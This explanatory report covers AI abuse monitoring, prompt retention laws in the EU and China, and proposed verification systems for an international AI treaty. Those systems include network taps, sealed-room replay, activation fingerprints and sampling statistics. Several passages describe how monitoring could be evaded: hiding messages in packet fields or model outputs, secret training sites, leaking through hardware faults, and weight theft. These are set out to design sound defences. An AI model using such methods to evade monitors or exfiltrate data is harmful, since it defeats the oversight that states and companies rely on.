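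A third case is harder for both newer designs. The hacktivist who attacked European parties switched between stolen keys from different owners, so each owner's records would have contained only part of the attack. A provider that holds all the text can compare those parts. When each customer keeps its text in its own account, the software can compare the parts only if some information leaves each account. OpenAI could notice that several customers had raised similar alerts in the same week, but it couldn't tell from the alerts alone whether one person was behind them.

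Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at the consultancy Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that zero retention shifts the burden of investigation but does not remove it. In August he said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. Less than two weeks later, EFS moved Anthropic closer to OpenAI's position. Large banks have security teams that can do this work, but a small company may have nobody to read an alert that arrives at the weekend.

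### Hiding data from the machine's operator

OpenAI promises that its staff cannot see the prompts, but not that its systems cannot read them. To compare prompts from different days, software that OpenAI wrote has to decrypt them, wherever they are stored. DeepLearning.AI's comparison makes the same point about Anthropic, and quotes Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, who described the monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you".

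Encryption normally protects data on a disk or in a cable. A program has to decrypt the data in order to work with it, and at that moment the machine's administrator can usually copy it from memory. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. Applied to the bank's prompts, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts everything in it with a key that never leaves the chip.
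2. When the monitoring program loads, the chip computes a fingerprint of its code.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret that the manufacturer built into it. The signed statement is called a remote attestation.
4. The bank's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program. Only if both are correct does it send the key that opens the stored prompts.
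5. The program compares the prompts inside the protected memory and sends out an alert if it finds something.

An administrator who copied the protected memory would get only encrypted data. If someone replaced the program with one that also saved the prompts, the fingerprint would change and the bank's service would not send the key. The bank still has to trust the chip and the approved program, but not every employee of the AI company.

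*private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Apple, Google and Meta already run private AI clouds. It warns that these give weaker guarantees than end-to-end encryption, which messaging apps use so that only the sender and recipient can read a message. An AI service has to read the message to answer it, so users must still trust the chip's manufacturer, the companies that run parts of the network, and whatever abuse monitoring is built in. Someone with physical access to the machine may also be able to attack the connections around the chip.

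The approved program could itself reveal too much. Even a yes-or-no answer can give away a secret if the question is specific enough, such as whether anyone at the bank has discussed buying a particular rival. Restricting what an alert can contain doesn't remove this risk. If each alert has one of 16 categories and one of four levels of severity, there are only 64 possible alerts, far too few to carry the text of a conversation, but a single alert could still reveal the planned purchase if one category were that specific. The bank therefore needs to know what the program looks for as well as how much it can send.

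The bank also needs to keep checking the program, because the provider will want to update its classifiers often as attackers change their methods, and every update gives the program a new fingerprint. Approving updates automatically would mean trusting the provider again, but examining each one may leave the bank without protection against a new attack for weeks. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* lists software updates among the open problems, along with appeals, incidents and deciding which components users have to trust. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy infrastructure, so the company is clearly interested in this technology, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned confidential computing when it announced its system.

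Customer-held keys also protect only the stored copy. The model needs the prompt in readable form, so the text passes through the provider's or the cloud company's computers before it reaches the customer's archive. Cognition, which sells coding agents, welcomed EFS by saying that "customer data and identities never leave our side". That can be true of the archive, but the prompts still have to reach Claude. To protect them while the model processes them, the operator would have to run the model in confidential hardware.

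### What outsiders could not check

DeepLearning.AI compared the two systems when they were new and found that neither company had explained how its software would read data that the company said it could not see. Neither had defined what counts as a cyberattack or as unsafe, and neither had published an independent audit. DeepLearning.AI also asked whether a court could obtain logs on a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI company.

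Customers have since been able to examine OpenAI's design in its white paper. An earlier version of Anthropic's retention page also referred customers to an Anthropic white paper, but that paper covered the June rule, under which Anthropic held the data, so it doesn't establish how EFS works. Even a correct design can work badly in practice, and customers have no test of either product comparable to the tests of OpenAI's working internal monitoring system in which METR and Redwood Research found gaps. Gogia thinks the architecture is entirely feasible and the hard part is verifying it.

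Anthropic has published error rates for the classifiers that check exchanges one at a time, but neither company gave any when it announced its system for comparing requests over time. Those are the most useful missing figures. Without them, a bank can't estimate how many alerts its staff will have to clear, and the public can't judge how much the extra month of storage improves safety.

### Logs that European law requires

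Companies have so far chosen how long to keep prompts, but some laws set a minimum. Under the EU's AI Act, the duty to keep logs depends on what people use a system for, not on how powerful the model is. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include many that select job applicants, grade students, assess people's credit or help the police. These systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime.

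Suppose a software company uses Claude to build a program that ranks job applicants, and an employer buys it. Under the act, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Each must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, sets a different period. Anthropic supplies only the general model, so it doesn't take on this duty just because someone built a high-risk product on it. The act's separate rules for general-purpose models require technical documentation but no archive of users' prompts, and the act doesn't require anyone to log an ordinary chatbot request, such as one for a recipe.

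It is less clear whether the log must include the applicants' details and the instructions to Claude. The act requires logs to record events that help identify risks, monitor the product after its sale and supervise its operation. It specifies what logs must contain, including input data, only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

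For other systems, a company might record only that the program gave application 4,512 a score of 38 at 10:02. An investigator who suspected discrimination would learn little from that entry without the application and the prompt. Companies will therefore have a practical reason to keep some of that text, but data protection law gives them a reason to delete whatever they don't need.

These duties are not yet in force. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Most systems on the market before the new dates will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. So for the next year, the act will not require the employer in this example to keep any logs.

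### Logs that Chinese law requires

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to record network operations and security incidents, and to keep the relevant logs for at least six months. This includes operators of AI services on the internet. The law doesn't explicitly require the logs to include what users typed, so an operator could read it as covering only accounts, addresses and times.

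China's 2023 deep synthesis rules, which apply to services that generate text, images, sound or video, require providers to verify users' real identities, for instance through a phone number or identity card. Providers must also review what users enter and what the system produces, using software or human staff, and keep the relevant network logs. A Chinese chatbot company therefore has to examine prompts, but the rules contain no general requirement to archive every conversation.

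The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, also from 2023, prohibit providers from unlawfully keeping prompts and usage records that could identify a user, or collecting personal information they don't need. But a provider that discovers someone using the service for illegal activities must warn the user or restrict the service, keep the relevant records and report the matter to the authorities. Those records would normally have to include at least some prompts, since the prompts are the evidence. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to a company's purely internal use.

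A further rule, in effect since September 2025, normally requires AI services to label what they generate. A provider may supply a file without a visible label if the user requests this and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then log who received the file and keep the log for at least six months. It does not have to keep the prompt, so an official who traces an unlabelled video to its user may not learn what that person asked for.

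## How rival states could check each other's AI use without reading it

A government can order its own companies to keep logs, but a treaty between rivals is harder to enforce. The United States and China would each want proof that the other was complying, and neither would hand over its citizens' prompts or its companies' models. No such treaty exists, but researchers have drafted one, and others have designed equipment that would let one country check a sample of another's AI use without any text leaving the building.

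### Why a treaty might have to cover inference

The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Cankaya also works. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping anyone from building AI that outperforms people at every mental task until it can be done safely. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of the number used to train DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model of the time. Inspectors would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models.

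Even a treaty that limits only training has to deal with inference, because the same chips do both. An operator who claims that a data centre is answering chat questions might be using it to train a new model. One remedy is for inspectors to insist on slow cables between chips, since training needs much faster links than inference does. Scher and Thiergart had explored this approach earlier. But reinforcement learning involves both inference and training. The model makes many attempts at a task, which is inference, and then trains on the results. A developer could produce the attempts in a data centre approved for inference and do the training at a small hidden site.

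An approved model could also do the forbidden research itself. Scher and colleagues consider this much harder to rule out than the training of a new model.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) considers more demanding rules. States might agree to keep their models' chains of thought readable, to run only approved models, and to forbid uses such as covert propaganda, fraud and help with weapons. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to catch is using an approved model for a forbidden purpose. Neither the size of a training run nor the share of chips doing inference would reveal it, so the verifier needs evidence about individual requests.

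### Who would run MIRI's agreement, and what they could see

The draft gives power to an Executive Council, which decides by consensus and whose first members are the United States and China. The council appoints the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which tracks chips and checks their use day to day. Either country can veto that body's decisions. Other states can join the agreement, but they get a seat on the council only if its members consent. The council may invite some of them to its discussions and show them sensitive information.

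Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. The inspectors' rights there depend on what the chips are doing:

- For a training run that needs approval, the developer must submit all the code and give staff of the technical body supervised access to all the data. The staff can also demand copies of the unfinished model. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, and they may not take any data away.
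- For other work, the technical body can use cameras, resident inspectors and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. It can require the operator to declare what the chips are doing, and can have some of that work run again to test the declaration.

The draft gives nobody a general right to read users' prompts. Its commentary says inspectors should see only what they need, without access to military secrets or sensitive user data, and it allows sensitive sites to rely more on automated checks. But if the technical body can't satisfy itself about a group of chips, the operator has to switch them off, so a state that refused to give enough evidence about its inference would lose the use of those chips.

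The draft is much less definite about how to monitor inference. Scher and colleagues write that it is "unclear how difficult it would be", and that they don't know whether the monitoring AI companies already do is comprehensive. They were somewhat reassured that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence by themselves. Models have improved a great deal since then, and they warn that monitoring could become more expensive, or even impossible, as models keep improving.

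### One request under Cankaya's system

Cankaya's design is meant to solve this problem with equipment that could be added to existing data centres. It is a working draft, and Cankaya asks specialists to find its faults. Suppose a hospital in Shanghai asks a model about a patient, and the United States is the verifier.

1. The model runs on a group of a few hundred chips. Guards, cameras and radio sensors watch the building, so that data can leave the group only through cables fitted with network taps.
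2. The hospital's question and the model's answer pass through a tap mixed with other traffic. The tap computes a commitment, a short fingerprint, for each batch of data. It can't tell where one request ends and the next begins.
3. The fingerprints travel to the American side through an optical fibre that splits in two. The Chinese operator gets an identical copy, recomputes the fingerprints from its own records, and so confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
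4. The operator keeps the plain text and writes a manifest, which lists the requests and the fingerprints that belong to each.
5. Some time later, the Americans choose fingerprints at random and send their choice over a one-way link into a sealed room inside the data centre.
6. The operator supplies the matching text, the model and the settings needed for an exact repeat. At least three sets of computers, one trusted by China, one by the United States and one by a third party, each check the text against the fingerprints, run the request again and look for forbidden uses.
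7. If the computers agree, the room releases a short answer. When nothing is wrong, this can be just the list of fingerprints they checked. Otherwise it identifies the fingerprints of the suspicious data.

The hospital's question never leaves the data centre, even in encrypted form. But if the draw picks it, an American computer in the sealed room processes it in readable form. The system's privacy depends on that computer being unable to transmit the question's contents to anyone.

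Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya thinks a chip that both sides could trust is out of reach for now, because someone can sabotage a chip during manufacture in ways that inspectors would probably miss even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The parts that both sides must be able to inspect are therefore optical, such as the splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together.

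The American computers in the room can even use powerful chips that the Americans distrust. A small control computer gives the chip the prompt and the model but withholds the operator's claimed result. Without that result, a rigged chip can't fake a match, so it has to do the calculation.

An operator might also hide messages in the traffic, for example in the serial numbers that computers attach to packets of data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that overwrites such fields with random numbers. Whoever picked the numbers could use them to send messages, so each side first commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers and a fixed rule combines them. If China's digits are 1011 and America's are 0110, the gateway writes 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match, which gives 1101.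 Neither side can steer the result, because each committed before seeing the other's number.

The verifier could recover text from the fingerprints if each one covered too little of it. A fingerprint can't be reversed, but the verifier could compute the fingerprints of likely phrases and look for matches. If each fingerprint covered a single token, the verifier could read every answer using a list of about 200,000 fingerprints. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that in a month, one specialised chip could try all plausible phrases of up to about seven tokens. They suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or computing each fingerprint over a hundred packets.

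### Fingerprints of activations

Because different computations can produce the same text, an operator might run an altered model that usually gives the same answers as the approved one, and the taps would record nothing unusual. Cankaya therefore proposes, as an option, that the sealed room also check fingerprints of activations from the end of an answer.

The check is stronger if the verifier sends fresh random numbers while the model is running. Suppose three activations are 2, −1 and 3, and the verifier sends 0.5, 2 and 1. The operator multiplies each pair and records the sum, 1 − 2 + 3 = 2. The operator couldn't have prepared that answer in advance, because it didn't know the random numbers, so it must have had the activations at that moment. A real check would use thousands of activations.

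The operator can put these numbers in a private part of the manifest that is readable only inside the sealed room, since activations can reveal the prompt. The fingerprints prove only that a particular calculation took place. They can't replace the probes and translations companies use to look for deception, because they don't show what the model was planning.

### How many records to check

Nobody could afford to repeat every request, so the system relies on chance. If the verifier checks each record with probability *s*, a single false record escapes with probability 1 − *s*. All of *k* false records escape with probability (1 − *s*)^*k*, so the chance of catching at least one is:

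1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

With one record in a thousand checked (*s* = 0.1%), the formula gives:

| False records | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

This works only if the operator can't predict which records the verifier will choose, which is why the operator must commit to all of them beforehand. The formula also assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. That is realistic for a record that doesn't match its fingerprint, but optimistic for a forbidden use, which a screening program has to recognise. If the program missed half of the violations it checked, the chance of catching one among 1,000 would fall from 63% to 39%.

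Checking a fixed share of records takes a lot of computing when a fleet handles many requests. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips handles 17 billion requests a day, so checking 0.1% of them would mean 17 million repeat runs daily. Checking a fixed number of records takes far less computing. If 3,000 random records all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand of all records are false, however many requests the fleet handled.

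But one in a thousand of 17 billion requests is still 17 million. If 1,000 forbidden requests were hidden in that day's traffic, 3,000 checks would have about a one in 5,700 chance of finding any. Sampling would therefore probably expose a state that uses much of its computing power for a secret project, but miss a small team designing a weapon. A treaty that forbade particular uses would need either far more checks or a live filter on every request, like the ones AI companies already run.

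The longer a state cheats, the more likely it is to be caught. A state that cheats every day and faces a 1% risk of discovery each day has about a 2.5% chance of going undetected for a year. Cankaya assumes that a state in the treaty would want to keep any cheating secret. If so, even modest odds of exposure may deter it, but they would not deter a state that was ready to leave the treaty once it had what it wanted.

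### Three ways to check a record

Cankaya's sealed room uses trusted replay, in which a machine the verifier trusts repeats the run inside the room and examines the model and the text. This machine might have a hidden way to signal to its owners. Cankaya thinks that shielding and deliberate noise can realistically keep secret signals from a data centre below some thousands of bits per second, but can't eliminate them. At a thousand bits per second, leaking a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years, but leaking a 2,000-character prompt would take 16 seconds. The sealed room therefore needs much stricter protection than the rest of the site. This protection is easier to provide there because the room may hold only three racks of equipment.

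With untrusted replay, the prover repeats the run on its own machines, and the verifier compares only fingerprints of the inputs and outputs. Very little can leak, but the verifier doesn't learn which program ran. A proposal called compartmentalisation would address this by limiting the size of each calculation. Repeating an inference run of a million tokens takes only about two megabytes of input, while repeating a training run on a trillion tokens would take about a million times more data and computing power. If every record stays under a suitable limit, the verifier can infer that the site is not doing large-scale training, but it can't tell whether someone is using the model to plan a cyberattack.

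A zero-knowledge proof could replace the repeat run. It lets the prover show that a stated calculation on secret inputs gives a certain result, without revealing the inputs. Here the secret inputs would be the model's weights and possibly the prompt. The verifier's machines would never handle the text, so Cankaya would switch to such proofs if they became practical.

These proofs are still slow. According to Cankaya, a system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. The verifier can reduce the work by checking only a sample of requests. In the fleet of 200,000 chips, 100 chips devoted to proofs could check about 11,000 requests a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. Extrapolating from smaller models, Cankaya expects each proof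 to take ten times as much computation for a model 100 times larger. An agent's prompt can also be a hundred times longer than the 2,048 tokens zkLLM processed.

Two technical problems remain. Most current proof systems require the prover to publish the model's general structure, which companies treat as a trade secret. The proofs also work with whole numbers, while AI chips round fractions in their own way, so the proven result can differ slightly from the one the chip produced.

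| | Trusted replay | Untrusted replay | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could leak | Prompts, code and weights, if the verifier's machine can signal to its owners | Little beyond the fingerprints | Usually the model's general structure |
| Main cost | A guarded, sealed room and a small group of computers | A small group of computers | Minutes of a chip's time to prove one short request |
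| What it fails to show | Whether the screening program judged a use correctly | Which program ran, and for what purpose | Whether the use was allowed, unless the proof also covers a screening program |

Untrusted replay may be enough to verify a limit on training, and it requires the prover to reveal the least. Verifying rules about how people use a model requires a system that examines the text, and for now only trusted replay does that.

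### What exists so far, and what it would cost

The taps are the cheapest part. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the materials for taps at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01% as much as the site. Monitoring the edge is cheap because text takes up little bandwidth. A group of 256 chips worth about $10 million produces about 385,000 tokens a second. Each token is sent with labels that bring it to about 250 bytes, so the whole group sends less than one gigabit a second, which an inexpensive network card can handle.

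For a site with 200,000 chips, Cankaya allowed for 100 times the expected traffic. That would take about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, or $885,000 in total. By comparison, the AI company xAI's Colossus 1 data centre cost about $9.3 billion. The $885,000 estimate leaves out installation, guards and the sealed room, so the full system would cost considerably more.

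Taps inside the building could also catch a secret calculation whose result never leaves the site. Tapping the links to storage would add an estimated 0.3% to 0.5% to the site's cost, and tapping the optical links between groups of chips would add 0.2% to 1.5%. Chips within a rack often communicate through copper cables, which nobody can tap at reasonable cost without the manufacturer's help.

The operator also has to store the traffic exactly as it was sent, including the wrappers, or it won't match the fingerprints. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of output from 100,000 chips would fill 1.26 million terabytes, on disks costing about €22.5 million, which is less than 1% of the cost of a site with that many chips. Sending several tokens in one wrapper would greatly reduce the amount of data.

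Much of the equipment is already on sale. The German stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic, so that regulators can reconstruct who traded when. But nobody has yet tested the complete system against a determined opponent. Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated their gateway in software, and the simulation handled about 39 megabits a second. They estimate that 100,000 chips could send about 8,000 times that much, although they expect to split the traffic among many devices. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot with network taps and repeat runs on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips.

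The most serious gap Cankaya and colleagues found is that an operator can hide messages in a model's answers. Unless rerunning a prompt reproduces the answer exactly, the changes that carry a message can pass for rounding errors. At about 0.1 bits per token, a site running 200,000 chips at full capacity could secretly send out 40 megabits a second, enough to steal a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact reproduction would close this channel, if large commercial services can achieve it.

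*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that developers could probably keep training despite the existing prototype checks, which leave too much slack. Stronger measures might slow them by at least a year. One would make the chips use more than 95% of their computing power for work the verifier can confirm, leaving little for secret projects. Another would wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a secretly trained model never lasts long enough to be useful. Cankaya estimates that a verifiable wipe would take tens of minutes for a group's working memory and hours for its solid-state drives, so wipes that frequent are not yet practical.

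### How much openness Plan A asks for

Cankaya's system is designed to reveal as little as possible. *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario by the AI Futures Project, proposes nearly the opposite for AI research. It describes Plan A, the group's recommendations for governments. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Plan A's default is what it calls total research transparency. Companies would develop new models only in special research data centres, and almost everything there would be open to the public, including code, experiments, prompts and the models' chains of thought. Anyone could request information from these records, and any information that left a data centre would go into a public database. A few things would stay secret, including the weights, the activations and some of the training data, and nobody inside or outside the company could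 look at them directly.

To prevent theft, the plan limits all outgoing data from a research site to about one megabyte a second. A thief could still send out a one-terabyte model in about 12 days, so the plan also relies on everyone being able to see what goes out.

Ordinary users would keep much more privacy than researchers. Separate data centres would run the finished models, and most chatbot and business use could have zero data retention if it used models behind the leading edge. The operator would have to log high-risk work, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics or the design of chip factories, and guards would carry those logs to the research sites for safety researchers to study. Retention would depend partly on how powerful the model is, as under Anthropic's 30-day rule, but also on what the customer is doing. Software would therefore still scan private conversations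 to identify high-risk work.

The plan accepts that openness would help secret projects. Its rough guess is that about 67% of new algorithms would leak under total transparency, compared with 47% if auditors published edited reports and 14% if researchers could not leave the site. It still favors openness because it treats bad regulation as a bigger worry than secret projects. If only officials and company employees can see the evidence, the officials have to rely on experts employed by the companies they regulate.

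This choice affects which checks a treaty needs. If research code is public anyway, the risk that a verifier's machine might leak it matters less, so trusted replay becomes easier to accept. A government that regards its AI algorithms as military secrets would probably reject Plan A's default and want something closer to Cankaya's sealed room.

### False alarms, blame and the lessons of arms inspection

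A failed check doesn't show whether the operator lied, a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software mishandled an unusual case. The threat of exposure won't deter cheating if states can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every fault as cheating. Cankaya cites the confident but mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical signs.

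If one honest record in a million failed its check by accident, 11,000 checks a day would produce a false alarm about every three months, which diplomats could handle. Seventeen million checks a day would produce 17 false alarms a day. A treaty would need the larger sample to catch rare violations, but that sample would also lead to far more disputes.

Different failures call for different responses. An operator that can't produce text matching a fingerprint has failed the check outright, but one whose repeat run gives a different answer may have declared the wrong settings by mistake. If the computers in the sealed room disagree, no answer comes out and both sides have to investigate. These disagreements could leak information, because a machine rigged to fail sends its owners one bit, so the two sides would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate. Operators could also exploit genuine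 hardware failures, which Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 times a day at a site with 200,000 chips. An operator could send out about a thousand bits a day, or a sentence or two of text, by choosing where each interrupted answer stops.

Cankaya proposes extensive testing beforehand to learn what ordinary faults look like, and an agreed series of steps that ends in a finding of either error or malice. Cankaya leaves those steps for others to design. They might begin with a second repeat run and a larger sample from the same machines, then move to inspecting the hardware. People would need to see the text only at the last step.

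Even a confirmed violation may not show who was responsible. The evidence ties a request to particular chips at a particular time, but a government could say that a company broke the rules without its knowledge, and the company could blame a customer or someone using a stolen key. Cankaya's worst case treats a state and all its companies as one opponent, so the question doesn't arise there. A real treaty would have to specify when a state is responsible for what its companies' customers do.

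Arms control offers precedents for checking something secret. Inspectors confirming that an object is a nuclear warhead may not see its design, so engineers have built devices that measure its radiation in isolation and show only a yes or a no. The sealed room works on the same principle. But a warhead has a physical signature that can be compared with a known one, while two experts might disagree about whether a conversation about viruses is medical research or weapons work. The precedent therefore fits a rule such as "run only approved models" better than a rule about forbidden uses.

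The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a good model for taps at the edge of a building. For 13 years, inspectors could watch the gates of certain former missile factories. They could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile and X-ray some of them, but they could not enter the factories. The International Atomic Energy Agency has gone further, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in nuclear facilities around the world. These examples suggest that states can accept permanent equipment on their territory when it measures something narrow.

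MIRI's draft also allows inspections of suspected secret sites, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on satellites, spies and whistleblowers, which the draft encourages for this reason.

States have also excluded activities from treaties because they could not check them. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear explosions because they were hard to detect. An AI agreement could likewise begin with limits on training in large data centres and few rules about inference. Military use would probably be among the last areas states agreed to open to inspection. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI in sensitive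 areas such as weapons.

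## AI use that a central record would miss

A network tap or a company's log records only the AI use that passes through that network or company. Most heavy AI use probably passes through a few large companies, but people can now run capable models on equipment that no company or inspector monitors.

### How concentrated AI use is

Nobody has a reliable count of the share of the world's prompts that goes to the large providers. Each company publishes figures for its own services, and nobody counts what people run on their own machines. The markets for models and chips give a rough idea. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, counts four substantial providers of closed models, which customers can use only over the internet. OpenAI gets its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, according to the AI research group Epoch AI.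 A rule that covered about a dozen firms would therefore reach nearly all use of the leading American models.

The hardware is also concentrated by country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that about 75% of the computing power in its global dataset was in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, though smuggled chips would raise that figure. American law alone could cover much of the heaviest use. But these shares are a poor guide to AI use on laptops and phones, and data centres also use much of their computing power for training.

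Four kinds of use would largely escape a central record:

- **Private servers.** A hospital or a criminal group can run an open-weight model on machines it owns or rents. A company that rents out a bare machine knows who paid and for how long, but normally doesn't see the prompts.
- **Laptops and phones.** A model stored on the device can work without an internet connection, so only the device itself could keep a record.
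- **Services that cannot read their users' prompts**, such as private AI clouds built on confidential computing. The operator would still have account data, but no readable text to archive.
- **Secret state facilities.** Armies and intelligence services can run models on closed networks. Their own governments could log this use, but outsiders would not see the logs. This is an awkward gap for anyone who wants records of what leaders ask AI to do.

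### How far open-weight models trail

How much these gaps matter depends on how good the models outside the record are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the time between the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score and the day its weights became public. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points on a general index, while the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Kimi's lag was 93 days, and the lag for Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days. AI companies may have reached the same scores sooner with models they kept private.

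Anthropic's 30-day rule, which requires logs for Fable 5, began with the model's release on 9 June. On 4 November, less than five months later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index. Anyone with enough hardware could then run a model of similar general ability without keeping a log.

Other measurements give different gaps. Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of general ability and also has an index for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used exercises ranging from short tasks to a simulated company network that an expert would need about 20 hours to break into. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests, separating those with published questions from those with secret ones.

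| Measured by | What the tests covered | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various skills, published questions | 4 to 6 months |
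| *How far behind are open models?* | Various skills, secret questions | 8 to 10 months |

Open models do worse on test questions that have been kept secret, probably in part because published questions end up in training data. They also seem to trail closed models by more in hacking than in general ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

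On some measures, open-weight models have nearly caught up with the best closed models. In October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi 55 points on another of its indexes (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. A government that wanted to monitor only models "ahead of open-weight ones" would first have to choose a test, because the size of the gap depends on which test is used.

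### A capable model on one desktop computer

Anyone can download the files from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page, but running the model is harder because it is as large as Kimi K3. Even with its weights rounded to four bits, it is far too big for a single machine with consumer graphics cards, as 问舟 (2026) points out in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

An older and smaller model needs much less. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3-235B in July 2025. It scores 145.8 in Epoch AI's index, slightly above Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model that August, though the difference is within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scores 159.4.

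The model has 235 billion weights. At four bits, or half a byte, each:

235 billion × 0.5 bytes = 117.5 GB

In 2025 Apple sold a desktop computer with 256 GB of memory for about $5,600. The model fits in that memory, with room left for the conversation. It uses only 22 billion of its weights for each token, so the computer reads about 11 GB from memory per token. At roughly 800 GB a second, the computer could produce at most about 70 tokens a second, and even a third of that speed is several times faster than most people read. Rounding the model's weights lowers its quality somewhat, but the owner gets a private model that roughly matches a leading commercial one from the year before last month's releases.

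Smaller devices are also becoming able to run capable models. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance the best AI models had a year or less earlier. Phones need even smaller models, such as Qwen3-4B, which Cankaya used in the experiments on exact repetition and which takes up about 2 GB at four bits per weight.

### Why the treaty limit is 16 chips

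The desktop computer would fall well below the 16-H100 limit in MIRI's draft agreement. That limit makes sense for training. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and large training jobs might use half of that:

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

At that rate, a cluster at the limit would need two weeks to reach 10²² operations, where the draft requires approval, and about four years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins. Less precise arithmetic could halve these times. Scher and colleagues observe that training at the frontier takes thousands of these expensive, specialised chips, so inspectors have something to look for.

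Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, because many small clusters could in principle work together. But linking scattered machines is still difficult. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful attempt reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model. The article cites Plan A's estimate that training one such model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers.

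Using a finished model doesn't require this concentration, because each machine can answer its own users. Cankaya's estimate for a group of 256 chips is equivalent to about 1,500 tokens a second per chip, so 16 similar chips could write about 24,000 a second. The dating studio that used Claude sent about 170,000 messages a day. At 100 tokens per message, 16 chips could write a day's worth in about 12 minutes, though reading the earlier conversations would add to the work. The draft's limit would be of little use to anyone who wanted a record of all AI use, though the draft was never meant to stop fraud.

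The limit also counts computing power but not memory, and memory often decides whether a model will run at all. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 TB of memory, slightly less than the 1.4 TB that Kimi K3.1 Pro needs at four bits. NVIDIA's H200 is about as fast but has more memory, so 16 of them have 2.26 TB. A treaty concerned with inference would have to set a memory limit too, and lower it whenever developers learned to fit the same ability into a smaller model.

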